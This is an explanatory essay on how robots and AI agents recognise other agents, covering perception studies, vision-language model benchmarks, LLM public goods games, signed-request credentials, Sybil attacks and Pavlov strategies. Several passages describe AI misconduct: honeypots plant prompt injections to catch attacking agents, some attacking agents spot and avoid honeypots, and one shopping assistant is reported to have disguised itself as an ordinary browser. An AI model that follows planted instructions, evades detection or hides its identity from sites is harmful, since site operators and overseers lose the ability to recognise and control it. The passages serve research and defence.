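This version works on a grid where every move succeeds, but real agents push things, block each other and sometimes lack the strength to do what they want. Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, added a physics simulator. They made 500 animations, in the style of Heider and Simmel's film, of two trapezoids pursuing goals among walls and movable circles. Their model, SIMPLE, estimates the two agents' goals, relationship and strength, simulates how they would move,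 and compares the simulated paths with those in the animation. It then revises its estimates, focusing on the parts where the paths differ most.

Ying and colleagues tested SIMPLE on 100 of the animations and had 200 people judge the same ones. People identified the correct goal from 36 options 78 per cent of the time and the correct relationship (friendly, neutral or adversarial) 89 per cent of the time. SIMPLE's accuracy on goals didn't differ significantly from theirs in three of the four types of scene. It did worse in the fourth, where two agents wanted the same object for different purposes, scoring 59 per cent compared with 76 per cent for people. A neural network trained on the animations misclassified the relationship in all of these scenes, and often labelled the agents as collaborating. Two agents in a tug-of-war move together with the object, much as they do when they are carrying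 it.

Inverse planning has a serious limitation for agent pointers because it assumes the thing in question is an agent. To find out whether it is one, the robot also has to consider explanations without goals, as in the formal tests. SIMPLE likewise takes as given that the trapezoids are agents and the circles are not. It is also slow, because it needs many simulations for each judgement, and Ying and colleagues doubt that people work this way when they judge a scene at a glance.

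### Seeing agents that aren't there

Heider and Simmel's students were right that there were purposes behind the triangles' movements, because Heider and Simmel had chosen each movement. But the students attributed those purposes to the triangles, which have none, rather than to the experimenters. The delivery robot would make the same mistake if it attributed a remote supervisor's plan to the robot being supervised, although it might still predict that robot's moves quite well.

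Other mistakes are less reasonable. In a 2010 study, Gao, Scholl and Gregory McCarthy showed people arrowhead shapes that moved at random but always turned to point at a particular disc. The arrowheads seemed to hunt the disc as a pack, though their paths did not depend on where it was. When participants steered the disc themselves, the apparent pursuit also changed where they steered it.

Mistakes of this kind may be worth making if missing an agent is much worse than imagining one. Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass, and failing to run from a predator would be 100 times as bad for it as running from the wind. It should run whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 101, so it may sensibly run from the wind dozens of times for each real predator. Some psychologists think people evolved a general bias towards seeing agents for this reason, though others dispute it. Such a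 bias would suit a robot that is trying not to hit anyone, but would serve it badly when deciding whose cooperation to return, because in the earlier example it should assume agency only when the probability is above 56 per cent.

Designers can also trigger these cues on purpose. *fog* (2026), a paper on generating animations like Heider and Simmel's, describes how Disney's animators used principles such as squash-and-stretch and movement in arcs to create an "illusion of life". A manufacturer could use similar movements to make people more patient with a robot that follows a fixed route.

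Conversation is another powerful cue. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) relates people's reactions to chatbots to Heider and Simmel's film and Dennett's intentional stance. It argues that an AI system's performance can justify describing it as if it had goals or memory, but that whether it has capacities such as understanding or consciousness must be asked separately for each one. Someone who believes a chatbot is a conscious friend may therefore be wrong about its experiences but right to expect it to pursue the task she has given it.

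### Familiar and unfamiliar agents

To enable a self-driving car to recognise pedestrians, engineers typically collect a large set of images in which people have marked and labelled the pedestrians, cyclists and cars, then train a neural network to produce the same labels for new images. The network learns what pedestrians look like but doesn't need to learn what makes them agents, because the engineers have already decided that anything labelled "pedestrian" makes its own decisions, and they program the car accordingly.

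This works well as long as the agents on the street look like those in the images. But the network may give a shop-window dummy the same label as a shopper, and it can't determine whether a new kind of machine makes decisions if nobody has labelled one. The robot has to judge an unfamiliar machine by its behaviour, as the infants did with the circles.

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict the behaviour of many simple agents in a small grid world. The network summarised an agent's character from its past episodes and its state of mind from the current episode, then used both summaries to predict what the agent would do next. It learned to predict agents it had not seen before, including some that acted on false beliefs about where things were. But the researchers supplied the record of each agent's behaviour, so the network never had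 to pick the agents out of their surroundings.

Two benchmarks from 2021, AGENT and the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, use the method of the infant studies. They show a model several animations of a character pursuing a goal, then an expected ending and a surprising one, and test whether the model rates the surprising ending as less likely. On AGENT, an inverse-planning model generalised better to new kinds of situation than a neural network based on Rabinowitz's. The neural networks tested on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark mostly failed to form the expectations that infants have.

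### How vision-language models compare

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, don't need training on any particular set of animations. *Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See* (2024) tested them with cartoons like those used in infant studies and added ambiguous real-life scenes, because critics say the cartoons are unrealistic. Recent tests differ in how much of an agent's appearance they show, so researchers can compare familiar agents with less familiar ones.

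In *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning*, Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026) used videos of real people in which everything is visible. They asked 8,000 questions about how people and objects move and what the people are trying to do. Eleven human annotators averaged 90.6 per cent, and the best of 27 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 57.3 per cent. To test whether the models had failed to see what was happening, Gu and colleagues paired 200 of the questions with easier ones about something the model had to notice first. Six of the seven models tested this way answered 70 to 86 per cent of the easier questions correctly, at least 32 points above their scores on the original questions. So the models often recognised the relevant person or object but still failed to work out where it was going or why.

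A point-light display shows a person only as moving dots at the main joints, yet people can usually see at once that someone is walking or dancing. Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models*, asked six models to choose the right action or intention from three options. The models averaged 37.6 per cent on displays of a single person, where guessing would give 33.3 per cent. The human score was about 93 per cent, but it came from only two people. The models saw only eight consecutive frames of each clip, so they missed most of the movement.

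In *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025), Gemini 2.0 mistook a still image of dots representing a body for a constellation. Two newer versions did much better, but turning the image by 20 degrees disrupted the performance of every model tested.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, showed nine models twelve short clips of two moving triangles, which don't look like any agent. In four clips one triangle tricks, mocks or persuades the other, in four it chases or follows the other, and in four both drift at random. The models described what they saw, and other language models scored how much intention each description contained, from 0 to 5.

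The models averaged 2.3 for the clips with tricks and persuasion. In an earlier study with human raters, typical adults scored 4.3 and autistic adults 2.9. The models scored 2.0 for chasing and following and 0.9 for random drifting, so they didn't treat everything that moved as an agent. Their main error was to describe as mere movement what most people see as a social encounter.

Part of the problem may be the format of the clips. Zhang and colleagues turned each one into a grid of sixteen still frames, which the models had to read in order. None of the nine models attributed the most intention to the social clips and the least to the random ones when the frames had no numbers, but five did when the frames were numbered. But showing the frames in reverse order barely changed the average scores of the four models tested that way. Heider and Simmel's students also saw living beings in a reversed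 film, so this doesn't prove that the models ignore time. Still, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models match patterns of motion without following the sequence of events.

A model that has identified an agent may still fail to use what it knows about that agent. In another test by Zhang and colleagues, a figure called the director stands on the far side of a table and can't see one of three blocks. When asked which blocks the director could see, the models were right 71 per cent of the time. But when the director asked for the largest block to be moved, they chose the right one only 12 per cent of the time, and usually picked the one the director couldn't see. Adults make this mistake too, though less often. Asking the models what the director could see just before they chose raised their score to 59 per cent, and one model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, made no mistakes. Newer models may do as well.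 The delivery robot would need to use its knowledge that a pedestrian can't see it behind a van when deciding how to move.

Models seem to rely on words where they can. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models answer questions about the mental states of film characters only slightly better when they have the video as well as a transcript. The survey also describes Decrypto, a word-guessing game in which a model must keep track of what its partner knows. Language models did worse at it than people and a simple program that compares word meanings. Models trained to reason at length did worse than older ones without that training.

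### Telling a language model who its partner is

Two language models that meet online can't watch each other move, so each has to rely on the other's messages and choices to recognise it. The evidence on whether they can do this is mixed, even for the easiest partner to recognise, a copy of the same model. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) cites one study in which models could distinguish their own writing from that of people and other models. It cites another in which models showed no consistent ability to later pick out their own answers to questions, and instead seemed to pick whichever answer they thought best.

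Long and Teplica investigated what happens when a model doesn't have to work this out. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3, in a repeated public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, both players receive 10 points and decide how many to put into a common pot. The pot grows by 60 per cent and the players share it equally, so a player who contributes C when the total is T gets

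(10 − C) + 0.8T

A player who puts a point into the pot gives up 1 and gets back 0.8. In a single round, a player who cares only about their own payoff does best by contributing nothing, and two such players get 10 each. If both contribute everything, they get 16 each.

The researchers told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing itself. They also told it to pursue the common good, told it to pursue its own payoff, or gave it neither instruction. The table shows how much a model's contribution changed on average when it was told it was playing itself rather than another AI agent, for pairs with matching instructions. In the reworded version, the researchers rephrased the instructions, stopped repeating the partner's name every round and no longer asked for reasons.

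| | Common good, original | Common good, reworded | Own payoff, original | Own payoff, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

In the original version, selfish models contributed two to three points more when they believed they were playing themselves. The earlier argument about twin robots could explain this. If a player expects its copy to add m points for each point it adds, each point it contributes returns 0.8(1 + m) points, which is more than one when m is above 0.25. But this doesn't explain why models pursuing the common good contributed less when they believed they were playing a copy, and the effect on selfish models nearly vanished or reversed after the rewording. The models rarely mentioned playing against themselves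 in their reasoning, so Long and Teplica are unsure what caused the differences.

They also ran games among four real copies of the same model. Claude Sonnet 4 with the common-good instruction contributed up to nearly 2.5 points more when it was told that it was playing copies of itself, whereas in the two-player games it had contributed slightly less to a supposed copy. Only 7 of the 12 comparisons among copies were statistically significant.

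Claude Sonnet 4 was sometimes confused about whom it was dealing with. In a few dozen of the 18,000 rounds of the original version, it wrote about "the human", for instance noting that the human had repeated the rules, when the researchers' program had repeated them. Once it remarked that its opponent's name suggested another AI, which might think differently from a human player.

Long and Teplica gave each model its agent pointer by naming its partner, and in the two-player games that pointer was false. Their results show that such a label can change how a model plays, but not that a model could work out the label for itself. The label might also matter less in practice. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that simple games provide little evidence about real behaviour, because models are sensitive to wording, have probably seen the classic games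 in training, and may notice that they are being tested.

The Cooperative AI Foundation proposes studying the separate properties that lead to cooperation, including what a system assumes about unknown features of other agents. A researcher could study those assumptions in the public goods game by leaving out the label that tells a model who its partner is. She could pair the model sometimes with a copy of itself and sometimes with a script that always contributes ten points, and see whether the model ever contributes less to find out which partner it has.

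## Identifying AI agents by credentials

Recognising an unfamiliar agent from its behaviour is slow and unreliable, so engineers often have agents identify themselves and provide evidence that is hard to forge. Similarly, a police officer can look up a car's number plate in a registry to find the person responsible for the car, rather than trying to work this out from the car's movements.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison and describes three tools. Identity binding links an agent, or one of its actions, to a person or company that the law already recognises. Certification backs up claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how much autonomy its user has given it. An agent ID holds this information for one instance of an agent, which has its own user, memory and tools.

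Binding an agent to a legal identity doesn't require publishing that identity. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only for a lawsuit, or a credential could confirm only that some real person is responsible. Several parties may share responsibility, such as the employee who uses the agent, the manager who reviews its work and the company that employs them both. Chan and colleagues note that an agent can already shop or bank under its user's login, but they knew of no comparable system for two agents that meet.

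### One signed request, step by step

Websites commonly recognise automated visitors by their network address or by a line of text in which the visiting program names itself. Anyone can copy the text, and cloud companies rent out their addresses to many customers. An agent could agree on a password with individual sites, but not with every site on the internet.

Web Bot Auth replaces these methods with digital signatures. An operator signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the operator's public key. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the details.

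Suppose several delivery firms share a charging bay, and their robots book slots on the bay owner's website. A robot from Kestrel, a firm that has never used the bay, tries to book a slot.

1. Kestrel creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public key in a directory at a standard place on its own website. No authority issues this identity. Kestrel has it because it controls the web address.
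2. The robot writes its request and signs several items: the name of the bay's website, the address of Kestrel's directory, the times when the signature was made and when it expires, a code derived from the public key, and a tag that marks it as a Web Bot Auth signature.
3. The robot sends the request and the signature together.
4. The bay's server fetches Kestrel's directory over an encrypted connection and finds the public key that matches the code. It can keep a copy for later visits.
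5. The server checks the signature against that key and checks that it hasn't expired. If the robot had sent no signature, the server could have refused the request and asked for one.
6. The server records the directory's address together with the key, then decides by its own rules whether to grant the slot.

The server now knows that someone holding a key published at Kestrel's address signed the message. Meunier and Major say that this doesn't establish who operates the robot, whether it is benign or whether anyone has authorised the request.

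The signature doesn't even prove that the request is the original. The signature in step 2 covers the name of the website but not the page or the content of the message. Until the signature expires, someone who copied the request could attach it to a different request, such as one that cancels Kestrel's slot. The draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours, and Kestrel can narrow their use further by signing the page address and a digest of the content. According to *web-bot-auth*, an explainer on a personal blog, the internet company Cloudflare already checks these signatures and recommends that they expire after about a minute.

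The server must also look up the address and the key as a pair. Suppose a rival firm, Magpie, publishes a key in its own directory and uses it to make an honest booking. Magpie then signs a second request with the same key but gives Kestrel's address. A server that looks up the key alone will find it, accept the signature and attribute whatever Magpie does next to Kestrel. Kestrel would not find out, because the server never contacts Kestrel's directory, and it couldn't stop the impersonation by changing its own keys.

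Web Bot Auth is still a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The September 2026 version expires in March 2027 unless a newer version replaces it. According to the same blog, the working group had aimed to submit its specifications for approval by the end of April 2026.

Other documents let an agent describe itself in more detail. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a companion draft, proposes a machine-readable card for agents that sign their requests. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents from different developers work together, also has an "agent card", listing an agent's name, its skills and how to contact it. These cards contain claims made by whoever wrote them. A signature can show that Kestrel wrote "this robot always leaves the bay tidy", but to find out whether that's true,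 the bay's owner would need a certifier that has tested the robot, or its own experience with the robot.

### Which jobs of a pointer a credential does

A valid signature helps with some of the five jobs of an agent pointer much more than with others.

| Job | What the signature gives the bay's owner | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Find a candidate | A message from someone who holds a key | Which machine in the yard sent it, and whether other machines are there that send nothing |
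| Bound it | The address under which the operator chose to sign | Whether one robot, a whole fleet or several customers are using that address |
| Judge that it is an agent | Nothing | Whether a planner or a fixed script wrote the request |
| Keep track of it | A link between all requests signed under the same address | Whether the operator also uses other addresses |
| Attach goals to it | At most, a firm to ask | What the robot or the firm wants |

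Credentials are most useful for keeping track of a party over time, which Meunier and Major make a main objective of their protocol. A site should be able to tell that it is dealing with the same party as before, even after that party has replaced its keys. Tit-for-tat depends on this, and it also helps with repeated-game results that depend on knowing who deviated. If the bay admits only robots with signed bookings, the firms at least know whose robots were there on an evening when someone left rubbish behind.

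The operator, however, decides which robots share an identity. Kestrel can sign for its whole fleet under one address, or give each robot its own. If it uses one address and rents its robots to several shops, the bay's owner may punish one shop for another's mess. The protocol doesn't show whom a robot is acting for. A message may carry two signatures, for example one from the robot and one from a company that forwards its requests, but the company's signature shows only that the robot's signature was there, not that the company consented to the request.

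A script that books the same slot every night can have exactly the same credential as a system that plans around its rivals, so the bay's owner can't tell from the signature whether the sender will respond to incentives. Identity binding can partly make up for this. If the credential can be traced to a company, the owner can direct threats and offers to the company, even if its robot is a simple device. The company can respond to those incentives, though it may not be the agent that chose the slot.

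On a pavement, the delivery robot would also have to match a signed message to one of the machines in front of it, as it would with source code. It could ask the sender to flash its lights, which would usually be enough unless the sender passed the request on to another machine.

A signature also doesn't show an agent's reputation. The draft provides no way for sites to share their assessments of an agent, so each site has to keep its own records unless someone builds a separate system for sharing them.

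### Finding agents that don't declare themselves

Signing is voluntary, and Meunier and Major say that their protocol is for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. An unsigned request could come from a person, an old program or an agent whose operator wants to stay anonymous. As long as most traffic is unsigned, a missing signature is weak evidence about who or what sent a request.

Security researchers look for undeclared agents with honeypots, which are fake computers they leave open to attack to watch what intruders do. *LLM Agent Honeypot*, an early example from 2024, added prompt injections, which are instructions planted in the text an intruder reads. A language model may obey an instruction to run an odd command, while a person would probably ignore it and a fixed script couldn't understand it.

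*LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) also measured how fast intruders replied. Test agents built on GPT-4o typically answered within 1.7 seconds, even when responding to an injected instruction, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Most of the bots that attacked the public honeypot also answered in under 1.7 seconds, so speed can separate programs from people but not language models from simple scripts. It is most useful as a second check, because an intruder that obeys an injected instruction within two seconds is unlikely to be a person.

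Even a good test gives many false alarms when agents are rare. Suppose that 100 of a site's 100,000 visitors are undeclared agents, and a test flags 90 per cent of agents and 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 90 agents and 999 others, so only about 8 per cent of the flagged visitors are agents. A researcher studying attacks can sort through the flagged visitors by hand, but a shop that blocked them all would turn away about 11 other visitors for every agent it blocked.

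Attackers also adapt. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the model and supporting software behind an attack, notes that developers increasingly train models to resist the prompt injections that early honeypots relied on. It also reports a test in which an attacking agent correctly identified open-source honeypots 97 per cent of the time when its prompt listed clues to look for, and 19 per cent when it didn't. In another project, attacking agents could skip any machine they suspected of being a honeypot. A count of the agents caught in honeypots is therefore likely to leave out the most careful ones.

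Some newer traps do more than plant instructions. One adds fake files and services during an attack, based on what the agent has done so far. Another leaves booby-trapped files that run the defender's code on the attacker's machine. This may reveal much more about the operator than a reply time does, but it works only if the agent takes the files.

### Amazon and Perplexity

Companies with ordinary commercial aims may also leave their agents undeclared, because a site can use a declaration to block an agent. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that Perplexity agreed in 2024 to pause such shopping, then resumed it with the assistant disguised as an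 ordinary Chrome browser. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Perplexity called the suit an attempt to keep out agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising.

In March 2026, a federal judge ordered Perplexity to stop its AI assistant from accessing Amazon's computers, finding that the company had probably broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers. Further court orders kept the ban from taking effect while Perplexity appealed, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), and the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned it on 4 August. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that liability under the law depends on which person accessed the computer. The court held that the assistant is "a tool, not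 a person", and that the users, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

The remotely supervised pavement robot raised the same problem, but here there are more candidates. The Comet assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next, according to the court's description in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Perplexity's software therefore chooses the steps towards a goal the user has chosen. A seller who wants the order has to offer what the user wants, but Amazon has to deal with Perplexity if it wants the assistant to stop disguising itself. A signature would have shown Amazon that Comet was visiting, but not whether the user or Perplexity was legally responsible.

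The court's decision covers only "access" under this law and a similar Californian one. It left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, who runs the blog where McCarthy was writing, thinks the opinion encourages courts to examine what AI providers do to help their users. A provider that helps enough could become the legally relevant actor, but nobody yet knows how much help that would take.

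On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that, in the latest ruling, a federal judge in California dismissed part of the amended suit but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead. The appeals court had relied partly on the fact that screen information passed through the user's own device, so who accessed Amazon may depend on how a particular version of the software works.

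Meanwhile, Amazon has blocked another agent, Meta's assistant Muse. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaint that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. But Amazon had also asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and Meta had refused. An agent that expects a site to block it has little reason to sign its requests. Signing becomes attractive only if sites offer some benefit to agents that identify themselves and deny it to other agents.

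### The cost of cheap pseudonyms

Even if every agent signed its requests, one operator could sign under many names. In a Sybil attack, someone creates many false identities to gain influence over a system, for example to win an online vote. With enough names, an operator can also claim extra shares in a bargain, or have its agents vouch for each other until they look trustworthy. Web Bot Auth doesn't prevent this, because it allows an operator to abandon one address and set up another, and one website can host many identities at different addresses.

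New names can damage cooperation even if everyone uses only one at a time. Friedman and Resnick (1999) calculated the damage in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (journal version 2001). In their model, a large population pairs off at random each round to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves for good and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see what each name has done in the past, but anyone can take a new name for free and look like a newcomer.

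If nobody could change names, a simple rule would be enough: cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule last time, and defect against anyone who broke it. The rule fails when players can change names freely, because a player can defect, get 2, return under a new name and do the same again. If the whole population played grim trigger, cooperation would still work in theory, but in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every round, and one mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

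Friedman and Resnick's solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets a veteran, the newcomer cooperates, and the veteran defects with probability q. (A public random signal tells everyone when to do this, so that nobody mistakes it for cheating.) If we ignore mistakes, which are rare, the expected payoffs in a round are

- 1 − 2q(1 − α) for a newcomer;
- 1 + qα for a veteran.

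A veteran who cheats gains 1 immediately. With probability 1 − α they are still playing in the next round, where they have to start again as a newcomer and get q(2 − α) less than a veteran would. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

(1 − α) × q × (2 − α) ≥ 1

Suppose a tenth of the players leave after each round (α = 0.1). The smallest q that works is about 0.58. Newcomers then get about −0.05 in their first round, and veterans get about 1.06. The average payoff over all players is 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95, compared with 1 if names were permanent.

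Friedman and Resnick also proved that no other equilibrium does noticeably better when the population is large and mistakes are rare but do happen. Punishing newcomers only after a round in which someone defected helps little, because in a large population someone defects in nearly every round. As long as names are free, honest newcomers have to be punished too, because some newcomers may have defected under earlier names.

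The loss is about 5 per cent in this example and about 14 per cent if a quarter of the players leave each round. This matters for AI agents because many instances exist for only one task. If every instance has its own name, most agents that visit a site are newcomers, and distrusting newcomers causes large losses. If the name belongs to a firm that operates for years, its instances can share a reputation that each of them has reason to protect.

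A fee for each new name can replace the dues. Newcomers are then welcome immediately, and a cheat has to pay again to return. However, a fee hurts some players more than others. Suppose a tenth of the players leave each round, and a fee hurts rich players a hundredth as much as poor ones. To stop a rich player from cheating, the fee must be at least 1 ÷ (0.9 × 0.01), or about 111. A poor player expects to gain only about 10 from taking part, so the fee would keep them out. Among delivery firms, a fee large enough to matter to a big company might exclude a new firm with two robots.

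Friedman and Resnick preferred to give each person one permanent pseudonym for each community. An intermediary would have to make sure that nobody gets two, which it can do without learning who uses which name. In their illustration, the applicant writes a new name on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks that she hasn't applied before, then signs the envelope without opening it, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the sheet. The applicant removes the sheet and has a certified name that the intermediary has never seen. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature does the same electronically.

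With these pseudonyms, the players can cooperate fully again, apart from mistakes. Someone could still collect several names by borrowing other people's real identities, though Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to lend theirs. An intermediary could also guess who owns a name if it first appears just after someone applied, so applicants should wait a random time before using their new names.

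For AI agents, the scheme would limit each person or company to one name, but a firm could still run a thousand robots under that name. Its partners wouldn't know how the robots divide up their work or what each one is trying to do, but the firm couldn't separate itself from any robot's record.

Cooperation in this scheme depends on the players defecting against anyone who has only an ordinary name, which gives everybody a reason to get a permanent one. An online market could adopt such a rule for agents that want to trade there, but the delivery robot couldn't use it on the pavement, where most of those it meets are pedestrians with no credential.

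## Cooperating without identifying the other agents

Most of the methods so far require the delivery robot to identify its partner by sight, behaviour or signature. The strategies Demski preferred do not require this, because they respond only to the robot's own results.

### Pavlov after a mistake

The simplest strategy of this kind is Pavlov, which biologists also call win-stay, lose-shift. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a Pavlov player repeats its last action if it got 5 or 3, and switches if it got 1 or 0.

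Suppose two players have been cooperating (C), and one of them defects (D) by accident in round 2. The table gives that player's move first.

| Round | Two Pavlov players | Two tit-for-tat players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C |
| 2 (accident) | D, C | D, C |
| 3 | D, D | C, D |
| 4 | C, C | D, C |
| 5 | C, C | C, D |

In round 2, the Pavlov player who made the mistake gets 5 and so keeps defecting, while the other gets 0 and switches to defection. In round 3 both get 1, so both switch back to cooperation from round 4. The tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, averaging 2.5 a round instead of 3, until another accident interrupts them.

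Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund argued for Pavlov in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993). They simulated evolving mixed populations of strategies that cooperated with various probabilities. Successful strategies spread, and mutation added new ones. Pavlov unexpectedly did better than tit-for-tat, which had done outstandingly well in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments.

Nowak and Sigmund gave two reasons for this. Pavlov corrects occasional mistakes, and it exploits players who always cooperate. The second advantage protects the whole population from defectors, because unconditional cooperators do worse than Pavlov players and stay rare. Among tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators do as well as everyone else, so they can become common by chance, and defectors can then exploit them.

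Demski liked Pavlov partly because it takes advantage of non-agents without having to recognise them. With the payoffs above, a Pavlov player that cooperates with the engraved rock gets 3, which counts as a success, so it keeps cooperating. If it defects by accident, it gets 5 and keeps defecting until it cooperates by accident. If both accidents are equally common, it takes advantage of the rock only half the time in the long run and averages 4 a round. Tit-for-tat would get about 3, and a player that knew it was facing a rock would get 5.

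For *Human Cooperation in the Simultaneous and the Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (1996), Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski had people play the game. The sample was 58 first-year biology students in Bern, according to the evolutionary biology site Frozen Evolution. About 70 per cent used a Pavlov-like strategy, and 30 per cent used something like generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes forgives a defection. The proportions were the same whether players moved simultaneously or in turn, although theory favoured Pavlov only for simultaneous moves.

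However, the students' strategies were more complicated than Pavlov. They drew on several earlier rounds and earned more than either simple strategy would have. In a later experiment, more students used generous tit-for-tat when they also had to play the card game Memory, so playing Pavlov the way people do seems to take some effort. Neither experiment shows that people can cooperate without agent pointers, since the students presumably knew they were playing with someone.

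### Pavlov against a constant defector

A Pavlov player whose partner always defects gets 0 for cooperating, switches, gets 1 for defecting, and switches back. It averages 0.5 a round, half of what it would get by always defecting.

The defector alternates between getting 5 and 1, an average of 3, the same as it would get by cooperating. If it cares a little less about each later round, with γ = 0.9, constant defection is worth slightly more, about 3.1. So with these payoffs, two Pavlov players are not in equilibrium for any γ below 1, whereas two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium when γ is at least 2/3. Whether Pavlov deters defection depends on the payoffs. If exploiting a cooperator gave 4 instead of 5, the defector would average only 2.5, and a patient player would prefer to cooperate.

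Switching less readily might help. *Evolution of Learning among Pavlov Strategies in a Competitive Environment with Noise* (Kraines and Kraines, 1995) treats Pavlov as a family of learning strategies that differ in how quickly they respond to payoffs. In a noisy population of such strategies, the version that switches immediately often does poorly. New strategies succeed only if they learn slightly faster than the rest, because much faster learners overreact and slower ones can't spread. To choose a good speed, the robot's designers would need to know how fast its future partners learn.

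### The content/discontent rule

Pavlov also needs a threshold for which payoffs count as good. Anyone who has seen the payoff table can set it between 1 and 3, but the delivery robot has no table. *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2011) introduces a rule that doesn't need one and works for any number of players. This rule was Demski's main evidence that Pavlov extends beyond the prisoner's dilemma.

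Each player remembers a benchmark action and a benchmark payoff, and is either content or discontent. The designer scales all payoffs u to be at least 0 and below 1, then chooses a small experimentation rate ε and a constant c that is larger than the number of players, n. In each round:

1. A content player repeats its benchmark action with probability 1 − εᶜ. Otherwise it picks one of its other actions at random.
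2. A discontent player picks any of its actions at random.
3. If a content player's action and payoff both match its benchmarks, its state doesn't change.
4. In all other cases, the player's latest action and payoff become its new benchmarks. It is then content with probability ε^(1−u) and discontent otherwise.

A content player can become discontent even when its payoff rises, because any change in payoff triggers step 4.

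Marden and colleagues proved that if everyone follows this rule in a suitable game, the share of time they spend on the actions with the highest total payoff approaches 1 as ε approaches 0. This holds even if those actions aren't a Nash equilibrium, as with mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The players never communicate or see each other's moves, and they don't need to know that other players exist.

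The rule favours the highest total payoff because the players settle independently. The probability that they all become content in the same round is the product of their separate probabilities, ε^(n−W), where W is their total payoff, so a higher total makes this more likely. Once they have settled, they stay until somebody experiments, which is about equally rare whatever they have settled on. In the long run, they therefore spend most of their time in the outcomes they are most likely to settle on.

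Suppose two discontent players are in the usual prisoner's dilemma. We divide the payoffs by 5 and set ε to 0.01. (Strictly, we should divide by slightly more than 5 to keep every payoff below 1, but this hardly changes the results.)

| What they happen to play | Scaled payoffs | Probability that each settles | Probability that both settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.158 and 0.158 | 0.025 |
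| One defects | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Both defect | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.025 and 0.025 | 0.0006 |

They are about 40 times as likely to settle after mutual cooperation as after mutual defection.

The theorem requires the game to be interdependent. This means that whatever everyone is doing, any group that leaves somebody out can change the payoff of at least one outsider by changing its own actions. Without this, one player's discontent might never reach the others. Marden and colleagues give an example in which the column player can't affect the row player:

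| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 |
| B | 0.25, 0 | 0.25, 0.75 |

The total is highest when both choose B. But the row player gets 0.5 from A whatever the column player does. The two can therefore stay at A, A in the long run, with a total of 0.75 instead of 1.

Marden and colleagues designed the rule for systems such as wind farms. The aim there is to maximise the farm's total power, but each turbine slows the wind for those behind it in ways that engineers can't model well. When the wind blows steadily from one side, the rear turbines can hardly affect the front one, so the condition seems to fail. The condition would also fail on a pavement. If the delivery robot loses nothing by making a pedestrian walk round it, the rule gives it no reason to stop doing so, even if the pedestrian minds a great deal.

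### Why settling takes so long

The theorem describes what happens as ε approaches 0, and the results are much weaker for a realistic ε. With ε at 0.01, two discontent players in the example take about 80 rounds on average to settle. In the long run, both cooperate only a little over half the time, because the two outcomes in which only one player defects are together nearly as likely to persist.

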